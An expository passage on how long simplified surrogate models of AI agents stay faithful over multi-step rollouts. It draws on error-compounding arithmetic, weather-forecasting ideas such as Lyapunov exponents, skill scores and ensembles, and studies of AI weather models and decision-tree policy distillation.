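# How Long a Simplified Model of an Agent Stays Faithful

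## What it means for a simplified model of an agent to stay faithful

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, which affects the situation it faces next. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model that edits files and runs commands until a piece of software works. Most strong agents are large neural networks, and nobody can tell what such a network will do next by looking at its weights. People who want to explain or predict an agent therefore often build a simpler model to stand in for it, called a surrogate, such as a page of if-then rules or a smaller network.

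A simplified model of an agent, or surrogate, is useful only if it does what the agent does. Researchers mostly check this one action at a time, then use the surrogate to reason about hundreds of actions in a row. Weather forecasters face a similar problem, since a model that is good for tomorrow can be useless for next month. They address it with growth rates of small errors (Lyapunov exponents), batches of parallel forecasts (ensembles), and scores that compare a forecast with a simple baseline (skill scores).

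### A pole, a network and a tree

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, built an agent and a copy small enough to describe in full. The agent is a neural network that balances a pole on a cart in a simulator. At each step it takes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is changing) and outputs a push to the left or right. It learned by trial and error, earning one point for each step the pole stayed within about 12 degrees of upright. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the trained network reaches the end every time.

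The copy is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the same numbers. Each route through the tree has at most seven questions and ends in one fixed push. Al-Tamari and Kadour fitted the tree to a record of the network's pushes and then let it control the cart by itself for 50 episodes. It kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps of every episode.

If the question is whether the pole stays up, the tree is completely faithful to the network. But the network holds the pole nearly still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree can choose from only a few pushes and keeps switching between left and right, so the pole rocks from side to side. On a real machine, that constant switching could wear out the hardware. An engineer who used the tree to predict wear on the network's motor would get a badly wrong answer, even though the tree has a perfect success rate.

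### Testing a copy step by step, and letting it run

The obvious test of a copy is to take the states the agent went through, feed each one to the copy, and count how often the two pick the same action. That share is the copy's one-step fidelity. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

F = (1/|S|) × Σ 1{copy's action in s = agent's action in s},

where the sum runs over every state s in the test set S and each term is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. (Pushes of any strength hardly ever match exactly, so Al-Tamari and Kadour looked at the average squared difference and the correlation instead.) A high share can come cheap. One of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained on the video game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action at every step, so every copy matched it, and the match carried no information.

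In this test, if the copy picks the wrong action, the next state still comes from the agent's record, so the mistake doesn't affect the states that follow. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training neural networks on sequences, where the network receives the true previous value at each step instead of its own guess. In free running, the network continues from its own outputs. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) describes both modes and a weakness of teacher forcing that researchers call exposure bias, which is that a network trained only on perfect inputs is vulnerable to small disturbances in them. *Professor Forcing* (2016) uses the engineering terms open loop for teacher forcing and closed loop for free running.

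Free running produces a rollout, a run of many steps in which each step starts from the result of the previous one. The tree's 50 episodes were rollouts in which the tree chose the pushes and the simulator supplied the physics. Some surrogates, such as a network that predicts the next screen of a game, also have to predict the surroundings, so errors can enter through those predictions as well as through the actions.

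The faithfulness horizon of a rollout is the number of steps after which agreement between surrogate and agent, on a stated measure, falls below a stated level. Two existing quantities are similar. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define the horizon length of a language model as the first step at which the share of runs without any mistake drops below a threshold, normally one half. They judge mistakes against the correct answer, but the definition also fits a surrogate if the agent's action is used instead. Researchers who model physical systems use a "valid prediction time". *Learning dynamical systems with hit-and-run random feature maps* (2025) computes it by starting the surrogate from a true initial state, letting it run on its own outputs, and comparing its forecasts with the test data.

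A horizon depends on both the level and the measure in its definition, so it is incomplete without them.

### Path, outcome and statistics

A surrogate may reproduce an agent's path (the exact sequence of steps), its outcome (the final result of the run), or its statistics (how often the agent does each thing over the long run). The tree reproduced the outcome but not the path or the statistics. Its pushes differ from the network's, and the distribution of its pole angles over an episode has two peaks, while the network's angles stay close to zero.

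A copy that matches the whole path of a run also matches that run's outcome and statistics, but a copy can match the outcome and statistics without matching the path. Even a nearly complete match of the path guarantees little about the outcome, because one miss at the wrong moment can crash the vehicle. Qian and colleagues compared copies of one agent on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs for each action) in 73.0%. When each copy flew the spacecraft by itself, the tree earned 45.6% of the agent's reward and the regression 198.4%. The regression flew better, but it was not a more faithful copy of the outcome, because a surrogate that scores twice what the agent scores would mislead anyone who used it to predict the agent. Neither copy was much good for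 that purpose on this task, and this was not apparent from their one-step agreement rates.

A simplified model can get either a system's path or its long-run statistics right without getting both right. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow exponentially, no forecast stays on the true path for long, but a model that leaves the path early can still reproduce the statistics indefinitely. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) therefore treats the statistics of the long-run motion as the meaningful long-term target, and compares the cloud of states that a model visits with the cloud that the real system visits.

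A surrogate can also get better at fitting short windows of data while its long-run behaviour gets worse. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) used a form of teacher forcing to train surrogates of the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable example of chaos, then tuned them to give a higher probability to short windows of data. The tuning improved the fit to unseen windows but made the surrogates too stable, so nearby runs no longer diverged as they do in the real system. Choosing between the versions by short-window fit alone would have favoured the one with worse long-run behaviour.

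A model can match how often people make each choice at every step and still behave very differently, as a toy case in *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows. Two people choose 0 or 1 in two rounds. Person 1 chooses at random in round one and repeats that choice in round two. Person 2 also chooses at random in round one, then sees person 1's first choice and copies it in round two. If a model replaces person 2 and does the opposite of the choice it sees, each participant still chooses 1 half the time in each round, so checking frequencies round by round reveals no difference. But in round two, the two people always make the same choice, while person 1 and the model always make opposite choices.

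The gap also appears in data from groups of agents. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) fitted small statistical models to language-model agents that revise their opinions after hearing from neighbours. He scored each model on recorded updates and on whole group histories that it generated alone. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of individual updates in all 16 settings, but the benefit for group forecasts depended on which questions and networks the models had to transfer to.

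*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), which is about language models as substitutes for human subjects, sums this up as "surrogacy is level-dependent". It adds a further level, whether the substitute reaches its decisions by a similar mechanism. This relates to a second common meaning of "faithful" in the literature, where an explanation is faithful if it identifies what really drives the agent inside. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test is to remove the features that the explanation marks as critical and see whether the agent's performance collapses. Faithfulness in this sense is different from predicting behaviour. A tree could predict every push of the network using rules unrelated to the network's own computation, and a correct account of one internal cause could be useless for predicting step 200.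 From here on, "faithful" means faithful to behaviour.

### The usual calculation

Suppose the copy disagrees with the agent with chance e at each step, independently of everything before. The chance of no disagreement after t steps is then

(1 − e)^t.

With 99% agreement per step, e is 0.01, and the chance of an unbroken match is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. It falls to one half after about 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the same figure for an agent that has to get every step of a task right. Sinha and colleagues solve for the number of steps and find that the match survives with probability s for about ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps. For a threshold of one half and a small e, this is close to 0.69/e, so a copy with 99.9% agreement would last about 693 steps, ten times as long as a copy with 99% agreement.

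The calculation assumes that e is constant, that errors are independent, and that a copy never returns to the path after leaving it, and all three assumptions are doubtful.

An agent's error rate can rise during a run, which breaks a simplified model's assumption of a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that comparison, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes. The error rate rose as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, which showed that seeing earlier mistakes made the models more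 likely to make new ones. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the opposite objection, that errors in long texts concentrate at a few key decision points, roughly 5% to 10% of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes one by one), and that the rest become easier as context builds up. How much this helps depends on whether longer runs contain more key points. Suppose a run of 100 steps has ten key points, each with a 10% chance of error, and no errors anywhere else. The average error rate is 1% per step, and the run finishes without an error with probability 0.9^10, about 35%, which is close to the 37% that the plain formula gives (0.99^100). If a run of 1,000 steps has the same ten key points, its chance is also 35%, but someone who had measured 99% accuracy per step on the short runs and extrapolated would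 expect almost no long runs to finish without an error.

Independence can fail just as badly. A copy that agrees with the agent throughout 99 episodes and disagrees throughout the hundredth has a one-step fidelity of 99%, and its chance of an unbroken match is also 99% at any length. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found milder clustering in about 7,000 runs by 22 language models on tasks with software tools. When a model made a call outside the set of tools that most successful runs used, the chance that its next call was also outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points.

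Wang and colleagues write the general version as a product, (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N), where λ_t is the chance that a run fails at step t if it has survived until then. The familiar formula is the special case in which every λ is the same. These experiments all measure how well an agent does its task, not how closely a surrogate matches an agent, so they give reason to distrust the assumptions but can't be used to estimate the numbers for any particular surrogate.

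### A copy that recovers

The third assumption does the most damage, and a small example is enough to see it. Suppose that a copy which is on the agent's path leaves it with chance e at each step, and a copy which is off the path returns with chance r. If p(t) is the share of rollouts on the path at step t, then

p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − e) + (1 − p(t))r.

Copies A and B both start on the path. Copy A has e = 0.01 and r = 0, so it rarely errs but never recovers. Copy B has e = 0.05 and r = 0.45, so it errs five times as often but, once off the path, gets back in about two steps on average.

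| Step | Copy A on the path | Copy B on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| 25 | 77.8% | 90.0% |
| 51 | 59.9% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.0% |

A teacher-forced test measures only e, so it ranks A above B, 99% to 95%. A leads through step 10. B is ahead from step 11 on and stays at 90%, while A drops below 60% at step 51 and to about 37% by step 100.

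This follows from the equation's solution, in which p(t) moves towards a resting level of r/(e + r) from any starting point, and the remaining distance is multiplied by 1 − e − r at each step. For B the resting level is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, and the distance halves at each step. A's resting level is zero, but it would also be 90% if A had a return chance of just 0.09, because the resting level depends only on the ratio of r to e.

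The choice of level and measure can change which model stays faithful longer. If we require at least 80% on the path, A's horizon ends at step 23 and B's never ends. If we require at least 95%, B's horizon ends at step 2 and A's at step 6. If the match must be unbroken, B's recoveries don't count, and its horizon at one half is 14 steps, compared with 69 for A. A horizon therefore depends on how errors grow or heal as well as on how often they occur, while one-step fidelity measures only how often they occur.

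*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a "break" and a "repair" probability at each step to track whether a chain of reasoning is sound. These correspond to e and r but vary from step to step. Wang and colleagues add a third state for permanent damage. With a 3% chance of an error per step and a 5% chance that an uncorrected error becomes permanent, raising the recovery rate from 0 to 25% increases the share of runs that have not permanently failed by step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Their parameters are illustrative, as are those of copies A and B. Our example is limited because it has no permanent damage, and B's plateau depends on this. If some departures were irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending a message, B would also decline, but later.

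Real agents often recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) counted 1,202 errors by language-model agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, and found that the agents corrected 659 of them (54.8%) without help. On web tasks, agents corrected 66 of 201 (32.8%). Agents that noticed an error mostly did so within about a step, but the repair could take much longer, so a single constant r is a simplification too. A surrogate may well rejoin its agent for the same reason that agents rejoin their task, which is that a task can be completed in only so many ways, and different ways pass through the same states.

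The closest thing to a direct measurement for surrogates is an older study of language models as imitators of human text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how a model continued passages written by people with how it continued passages it had written itself. If errors piled up, the model should have done worse after its own text, and increasingly so as the passages got longer. For the main model, the ratio between the two conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on every measure of quality and diversity, for passages of 20 to 60 words, with no clear growth. The model could even write passable sentences after a passage of shuffled words. The study measured statistical properties of the continuations, not whether they matched the rest of a particular encyclopedia article.

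Recovery also affects how much Lee's 22.7 points should worry someone concerned that errors lead to more errors. Copy B is off the path 5% of the time after a step on it and 55% of the time after a step off it, a gap of 50 points, yet it still outlasts A. A copy can therefore have a long horizon even when its errors cluster, as long as the clusters end.

A very small comparison using real plant biology data showed a reversal like the one between A and B. Ruz (2026), in *Continuous surrogates versus threshold Boolean networks for modeling Arabidopsis ISR gene regulation*, modelled the activity of eight defence genes measured at nine points in time. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) predicted the next measurement with a smaller average error than a small neural network, 1.910 against 2.089. But when each model ran freely from the first measurement, the forest got 70.8% of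 the genes' on-off states right, while the neural network got 98.6%. A network of simple on-off rules got all of them right. Because there were only nine time points and Ruz had refitted the final models on the whole series before the free run, these results are evidence of how well each model can retrace a known path, but little evidence of how well it can forecast a new one.

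## Weather forecasts and the measurement of a prediction horizon

A weather forecast is a free run that starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, and meteorologists can later check how far it strayed from the real weather. Since the 1960s they have worked on measuring how far ahead they can predict, and much of what they developed applies to any system that moves forward in steps.

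### Sensitivity, and why the horizon may be finite

Around 1960 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz was experimenting with a simplified weather model on an early computer. According to a history from CIRA, an atmospheric research institute at Colorado State University, he found by accident that the output changed when he cut decimal places off the input numbers. He turned to a simpler model to understand why.

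In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz studied three equations for a fluid heated from below. Their solutions stay within bounds but almost never repeat. He showed that such motion is in general unstable, so two starting states too similar to tell apart can end up far apart.

He also gave a rule that anyone can try by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the original number was above one half, subtracts the result from 2. A tiny gap between two starting numbers is twice as large after one step and four times as large after two. If they start one millionth apart, the gap passes one tenth after 17 steps. Starting them a thousand times closer together delays this by only ten steps.

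Lorenz wrote in the paper that the limit for the atmosphere could be a few days or a few centuries. He suggested that the limit could be found, at least for a model, by comparing pairs of computer runs with nearly identical starting conditions. This was common practice by the time of Lorenz (1982). Researchers treat one run as the truth and the other as a forecast, then measure the forecast's error.

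*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days. At that rate, errors double 2.8 times in two weeks, growing roughly sevenfold. But a fixed doubling time doesn't set a final limit, because each halving of the starting error would gain a forecaster another five days.

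In 1969 Lorenz argued that this may not be possible in the real atmosphere. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from single clouds to waves that span a continent, and errors in the small motions grow faster and then spread to larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes 7 days to spread from the second-largest scale to the largest, 3.5 days to reach the second-largest from the scale below, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the scale at which the error began. In Lorenz's own calculation, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

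Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) argue in *The real butterfly effect* that Lorenz meant this absolute barrier when he spoke of a butterfly, rather than the milder fact that small differences grow. An article in *Physics Today* points out that the 1963 equations can't produce the barrier because they don't describe how flows of different sizes interact.

The argument holds only if errors double faster at smaller scales, which depends on how quickly the energy of the motion falls off as the scale shrinks. If the energy falls off steeply enough, the series above no longer converges and the limit disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), the main objection to the 1969 model is that its headline results used a shallower fall-off than theory and observation support for large weather systems. Even if the limit is finite, it may have little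 to do with everyday forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found in simulations of two winter storms that the errors in the starting state were largest at the largest scales, so forecasts of such storms may often fail long before errors spread up from the smallest scales.

Under the first kind of growth, improving a surrogate's one-step accuracy always extends its horizon, though by less than one might hope. Under the second, further improvements eventually hardly lengthen the horizon at all.

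### The growth formulas

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two almost identical runs of a system move apart. If they start a distance d₀ apart, then after t steps the distance is about

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt).

A positive λ is the mark of chaos, and a negative one means that the runs draw together. In Lorenz's doubling rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Setting d(t) equal to the largest error we are willing to tolerate and solving for t gives the horizon:

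T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance/d₀).

With λ = 0.1, a starting error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, the prediction horizon is about 46 steps. Halving the starting error adds (ln 2)/λ, or about 7 steps. The formula holds only while the distance between the two runs is small. Eventually the runs are as different as any two states picked at random, and the distance stops growing. Meteorologists call this saturation.

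A surrogate usually has a different problem. We can often start it from exactly the agent's state, so d₀ is zero, but it makes a new error δ at every step. Each step multiplies the existing distance by e^λ and adds δ:

d(t+1) = e^λ d(t) + δ.

Starting from zero, the distance after t steps is δ(1 + e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^((t−1)λ)), a geometric series with the sum

d(t) = δ(e^(λt) − 1)/(e^λ − 1).

The horizon is then (1/λ) ln(1 + tolerance × (e^λ − 1)/δ). With a tolerance of 1 it comes out as follows.

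| Growth rate λ | New error per step δ | Steps until the distance reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | about 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 47 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | about 36 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | never; levels off near 0.105 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | never; levels off near 0.525 |

Halving the one-step error in the first row extends the horizon by about 7 steps, while halving the growth rate extends it by about 12. When λ is negative, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the distance settles at δ/(1 − e^λ). The surrogate in the last row has a one-step error fifty times that of the surrogate in the third row, yet its distance never reaches the tolerance. This is the continuous version of the example of copies A and B, in which the copy that erred more often stayed faithful longer because it recovered.

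The formula assumes that every new error pushes in the same direction. If the errors are independent and have random signs, they partly cancel. Their squares then add up, rather than their sizes, and the typical horizon in the first row rises from about 24 steps to about 39.

It also matters whose λ goes into the formula. Let f be the agent's true step and g the surrogate's, and suppose that the agent is at state x and the surrogate has drifted to y. One step later they differ by

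g(y) − f(x) = [g(y) − g(x)] + [g(x) − f(x)].

The last bracket, g(x) − f(x), is the surrogate's error on the agent's true history, which is what teacher forcing measures. The first bracket, g(y) − g(x), is how much the surrogate's output changes because it is in the wrong state. A one-step test therefore measures only one of the two terms, and a surrogate that reacts too little to small differences may stay close to the agent for longer than one that reacts correctly. We can also split the same difference as [f(y) − f(x)] + [g(y) − f(y)], which uses the agent's sensitivity, but then we have to measure the surrogate's error at the states it reaches when it runs on its own, which a teacher-forced test doesn't cover.

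Weather forecasters distinguish error in the starting state (d₀) from error in the model (δ). Comparing two runs of the same model involves only the first, because both runs obey the same equations, while comparing a run with the real weather involves both. The two are hard to tell apart because the same forecasts can give different diagnoses under different measures of distance. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, notes that errors can double in a day and a half or less when measured in the height of the 500-hectopascal surface (the altitude, around 5.5 km, where the air pressure is about half its value at sea level), which suggests strong chaos. But when researchers measured the errors in total energy, the model was the main source of inaccuracy.

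### Skill and the 0.6 threshold

An error of three degrees may be excellent for a forecast two weeks ahead and poor for tomorrow. Forecasters therefore compare a forecast with a simple baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's error)/(baseline's error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The usual baselines are persistence, which predicts that the weather will stay as it is now, and climatology, which predicts the long-run average for the time of year. Persistence is hard to beat an hour ahead but useless a month ahead, when climatology is the stronger baseline.

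The crossover has a simple form. Suppose that a forecast varies as much as the weather does, with variance σ² around the average, and that its correlation with the real weather is ρ. Its mean squared error is then

2σ²(1 − ρ).

Climatology always predicts the average, so its mean squared error is the variance of the weather, σ². Persistence has a smaller error only while the correlation between present and future weather is above 0.5. A forecast that varies as much as real weather but is uncorrelated with it has an error of 2σ². This is twice the error of climatology, so its skill against climatology is −1.

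To state a horizon, meteorologists often use the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), which is this ρ computed over a map. At each point, let f be the forecast minus climatology, a the real weather minus climatology, and w a weight for the area that the point represents. Then

ACC = Σwfa / √(Σwf² × Σwa²),

usually after subtracting each map's own average from f and a. The common convention puts the end of useful skill where the ACC falls to 0.6. For a forecast of realistic strength, the squared error at that point is 0.8σ², which is 20% better than climatology. There is nothing special about 0.6. The longest forecasts of Vonich and Hakim stay above it for 27.5 days, but if the requirement is only that the correlation be statistically distinguishable from chance, the same forecasts last 33 days.

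Each score misses a kind of error. The ACC does not measure strength, so a forecast with every storm in the right place but at half its real intensity gets a perfect score. Squared error favours blurred forecasts, because averaging over several possible storms gives a smaller error than sharply predicting the wrong one. Networks trained to minimise squared error tend to blur for this reason. A surrogate trained the same way could score well while predicting a kind of average behaviour that the agent never shows.

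For an agent, a persistence forecast predicts that it will repeat its last action, and a climatology forecast predicts that it will take its most common action. If an agent takes one action 94% of the time and a surrogate matches it 95% of the time, the surrogate's error is 5% against 6% for the climatology baseline, so its skill is only about 0.17. The constant Ms. Pac-Man agent is the extreme case, because the baseline makes no errors and a surrogate cannot improve on it.

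### Ensembles, and what their spread should be

A single forecast doesn't show how far it can be trusted. Because the starting state is uncertain, forecasting centres run many forecasts at once, called an ensemble, and look at how far apart they get. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 forecasts. It varies their starting states by perturbing both the observations and the model's first guess at the current weather, within their uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional ensembles also vary the parameters for processes too small for the model's grid, such as individual clouds. Some recent AI models instead learn to produce a range of plausible outcomes from a single starting state, using random numbers fed into the network.

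The standard check on an ensemble is whether its spread matches its error. If the ensemble is right about the uncertainty, then the real weather behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution with variance σ². The average of M members has an expected squared error of

σ²(1 + 1/M)

against the real weather, and the members have a variance of σ² among themselves. For 50 members the typical error should be about 1% larger than the spread; for five members, about 10% larger.

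Too little spread makes the forecasts overconfident. If errors follow a bell curve and the typical error is twice the spread, outcomes more than two spreads from the ensemble's average will occur about 32% of the time, instead of the expected 5% or so. The spread may be too small because the starting states are too similar, because all members share an error from using the same model, or because small differences grow too slowly in the model. The mismatch alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which three ways of perturbing the starting state of Pangu-Weather, an AI model from 2023, all left the ensemble with too little uncertainty.

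An ensemble with the same spread every day can match the forecast error on average over a year and still not help distinguish a safe forecast from a risky one. A better check is to group forecasts by their spread and see whether the error rises from group to group.

### AI weather models and the growth of tiny errors

AI weather models are surrogates of the atmosphere. Most are neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further, they run freely, using each prediction as the input for the next. On common scores they beat the best physics-based models for up to ten days ahead, and they run ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. They are the best available example of a surrogate with a long, carefully measured horizon, so it is worth knowing whether they also have the right sensitivity.

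In the first test, Selz and Craig (2023, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*) ran an AI model, Pangu-Weather, from slightly different starting states. Differences as large as the uncertainty in today's observations grew much as they do in physics-based models, but tiny differences lacked the fast early growth seen in those models. Anyone relying on Pangu-Weather would have wrongly concluded that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely.

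A larger follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), compared six AI models with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. Selz and Craig started five-member ensembles with perturbations at 0.1% of their usual size and tracked the variance of the wind across members. In the most detailed version of ICON, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, starting in areas of heavy rain. Neither Pangu-Weather nor the much larger Aurora network showed this early burst. After about two days, the growth rates in all the models were similar.

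To measure the horizon, Selz and Craig repeated the runs with ten sizes of perturbation and recorded how long the variance took to reach a quarter of its saturation level, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. In ICON, the horizon stopped lengthening at about 12 to 13 days, however small the perturbation. These runs used coarser versions of ICON because the most detailed one required too much computation to run for 45 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, each reduction in the perturbation lengthened the horizon by the same amount, as in the simple exponential formula, with no sign of a limit.

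GraphCast, another AI model, seemed to do better, with a limit of about 15 days. But its early error growth was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and it weakened when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. In two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast error growth disappeared on the ordinary processor. The cause was probably rounding error in the chips' arithmetic, which acted as an extra perturbation. So GraphCast's horizon was plausible for a reason unrelated to weather, and nobody could have detected this from the horizon alone.

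Chen and colleagues ran four models designed to produce ensembles, with 50 members each. At large scales the spread grew realistically. But at scales of around 400 km, NeuralGCM's ensemble version started with a wind variance less than a tenth of that in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and never caught up. The other three started with about as much spread as these scales can hold, so their runs provide little evidence about whether tiny differences would have grown. This study and the main tests by Selz and Craig use a single start date, 26 June 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America.

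Vonich and Hakim instead take the missing growth as a sign that the atmosphere may be more predictable than meteorologists believe. They tested how accurate GraphCast's forecasts of 2020 weather could have been with better starting states. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each number in the starting state affected the later error, and adjust the state a little at a time to reduce that error. They fitted the first two days, then extended the window in three-day steps. In 732 cases, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and no case failed. In 61 cases with windows of up to 32 days, the forecasts reached the horizons of 27.5 and 33 days mentioned above.

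The adjustments to the starting states used the same weather that the forecasts were then scored against. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, not as a way to find them in advance. The model's sensitivity also helps the fitting, since a tiny change on day 0 can greatly change the run by day 20. Fitting windows longer than about 14 days required adjustments too fine for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In most cases the fit ended at day 14, after which the error began to grow as it does early in an ordinary forecast.

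The fitted states may also compensate for GraphCast's flaws instead of being closer to the real atmosphere. To check this, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same states. After four days, its error was 21% lower than without the adjustments, compared with 62% lower for GraphCast. Some of the difference has simpler causes, such as Pangu-Weather's inability to use all of the fitted variables, but much of the gain appears to be specific to GraphCast, which suggests that the adjustments partly correct for its model error.

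In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute both the good forecasts and the missing error growth to training data that leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without learning the error growth they cause.

One study tested neural networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the true equations are known. A network given only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network given all the variables at every step. But in the first network, the Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was about one-eighth of the true value, while the network with complete data had roughly the right exponent. All the networks had the same design and training objective,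 so the difference came from the data.

Something similar happens in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When the 24-hour network runs on its own, its ACC stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days and small differences grow slowly. In the 1-hour network, small differences grow fast, much closer to the rate in ICON, but its ACC stays above 0.6 for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the toy atmosphere, because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps per day, and each step can add error. The 1-hour network also produces too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

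Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This should be practically impossible in a physical model, because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time goes forward, and reversing them makes small errors grow rapidly. The networks had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere.

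In the toy atmosphere, the network's errors grew slowly while the true system's did not, so slow error growth in an AI model is weak evidence that the world is more predictable. The same may not be true of the real atmosphere, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that physics-based models are imperfect standards too. On present evidence, though, 12 to 13 days is a better guide to the limit for ordinary forecasts than 33.

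A surrogate can therefore forecast well and still have the wrong sensitivity. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the agent will do next. But people also use surrogates to ask what the agent would have done if its input had been slightly different, and whether a small change could lead it to take another course of action. The answers depend on the surrogate's sensitivity, so a good forecast record isn't enough reason to trust them.

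### What carries over to an agent

An experimenter who controls an agent and its surroundings can often reset both exactly and run them again. Nobody can do this with the atmosphere, and Lorenz remarked that, if all else failed, one could wait for it to return to a state it had been in before. If the surrogate starts from the same state as the agent, there is no error in the starting state, so any later difference between them comes from the surrogate or from randomness.

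The growth formulas carry over less well, because many agents choose from a list of actions. Two wind speeds can differ by a tenth of a metre per second, but there is no comparably small difference between deleting a file and listing it. A small difference inside the agent may have no visible effect for fifty steps and then change one choice, after which the two runs have little in common. The distance between their actions stays at zero and then jumps, so no exponential curve fits it. Lorenz met a mild form of this problem in 1963. A computer can store only finitely many numbers, so every bounded run on it must eventually repeat. He could ignore this because there were so many possible states, but a list of four actions is much too short to justify the same approximation.

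One can instead apply the formulas to something continuous, such as the pole's angle, the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions, or the numbers inside a network. Researchers have estimated Lyapunov exponents even for language models. But someone has to choose the measure. Meteorologists have physical reasons to prefer energy or pressure, yet Orrell's example shows that even their choice can change the conclusion. An agent that edits files has no obvious counterpart to energy. Counting the steps on which two runs differ would give a harmless reordering of two commands as much weight as a deleted database.

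Many agents choose their actions at random from a set of probabilities, so two runs from the same start can differ from the first step, and even a perfect surrogate may not match a particular run. Selz and Craig had the same problem with GenCast, an AI weather model that uses randomness in each forecast, so they gave every forecast in the ensemble the same random numbers. Doing this with an agent would isolate the effect of the starting state, but it would also remove the variety that its users will see.

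Suppose an agent picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2 at every step. Two runs of this agent match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of steps, and this rate is the agent's self-agreement. A surrogate with exactly the right probabilities also matches the agent 68% of the time. A surrogate that always predicts the more common action matches 80% of the time, though it never predicts the action the agent takes on the other 20% of steps. It scores higher for the same reason that a blurred weather map has a smaller squared error than a realistic one. Showing that it is the worse model requires running the agent and the surrogate many times each and comparing the two ensembles.

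## Decision trees that copy a reinforcement-learning agent

Many game-playing and control agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Once trained, they often take the same action whenever they meet the same state, so a surrogate could in principle match them at every step. Copying an agent's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, into a simpler model is called policy distillation.

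The basic method is to run the agent, label each state it visits with the action it took there, and fit a decision tree to the labelled states. Qian and colleagues did this on Ms. Pac-Man with 1,000 episodes from each agent. The fitting program tries many yes-or-no questions about a state, keeps the one that best separates states with different actions, and repeats this within each branch.

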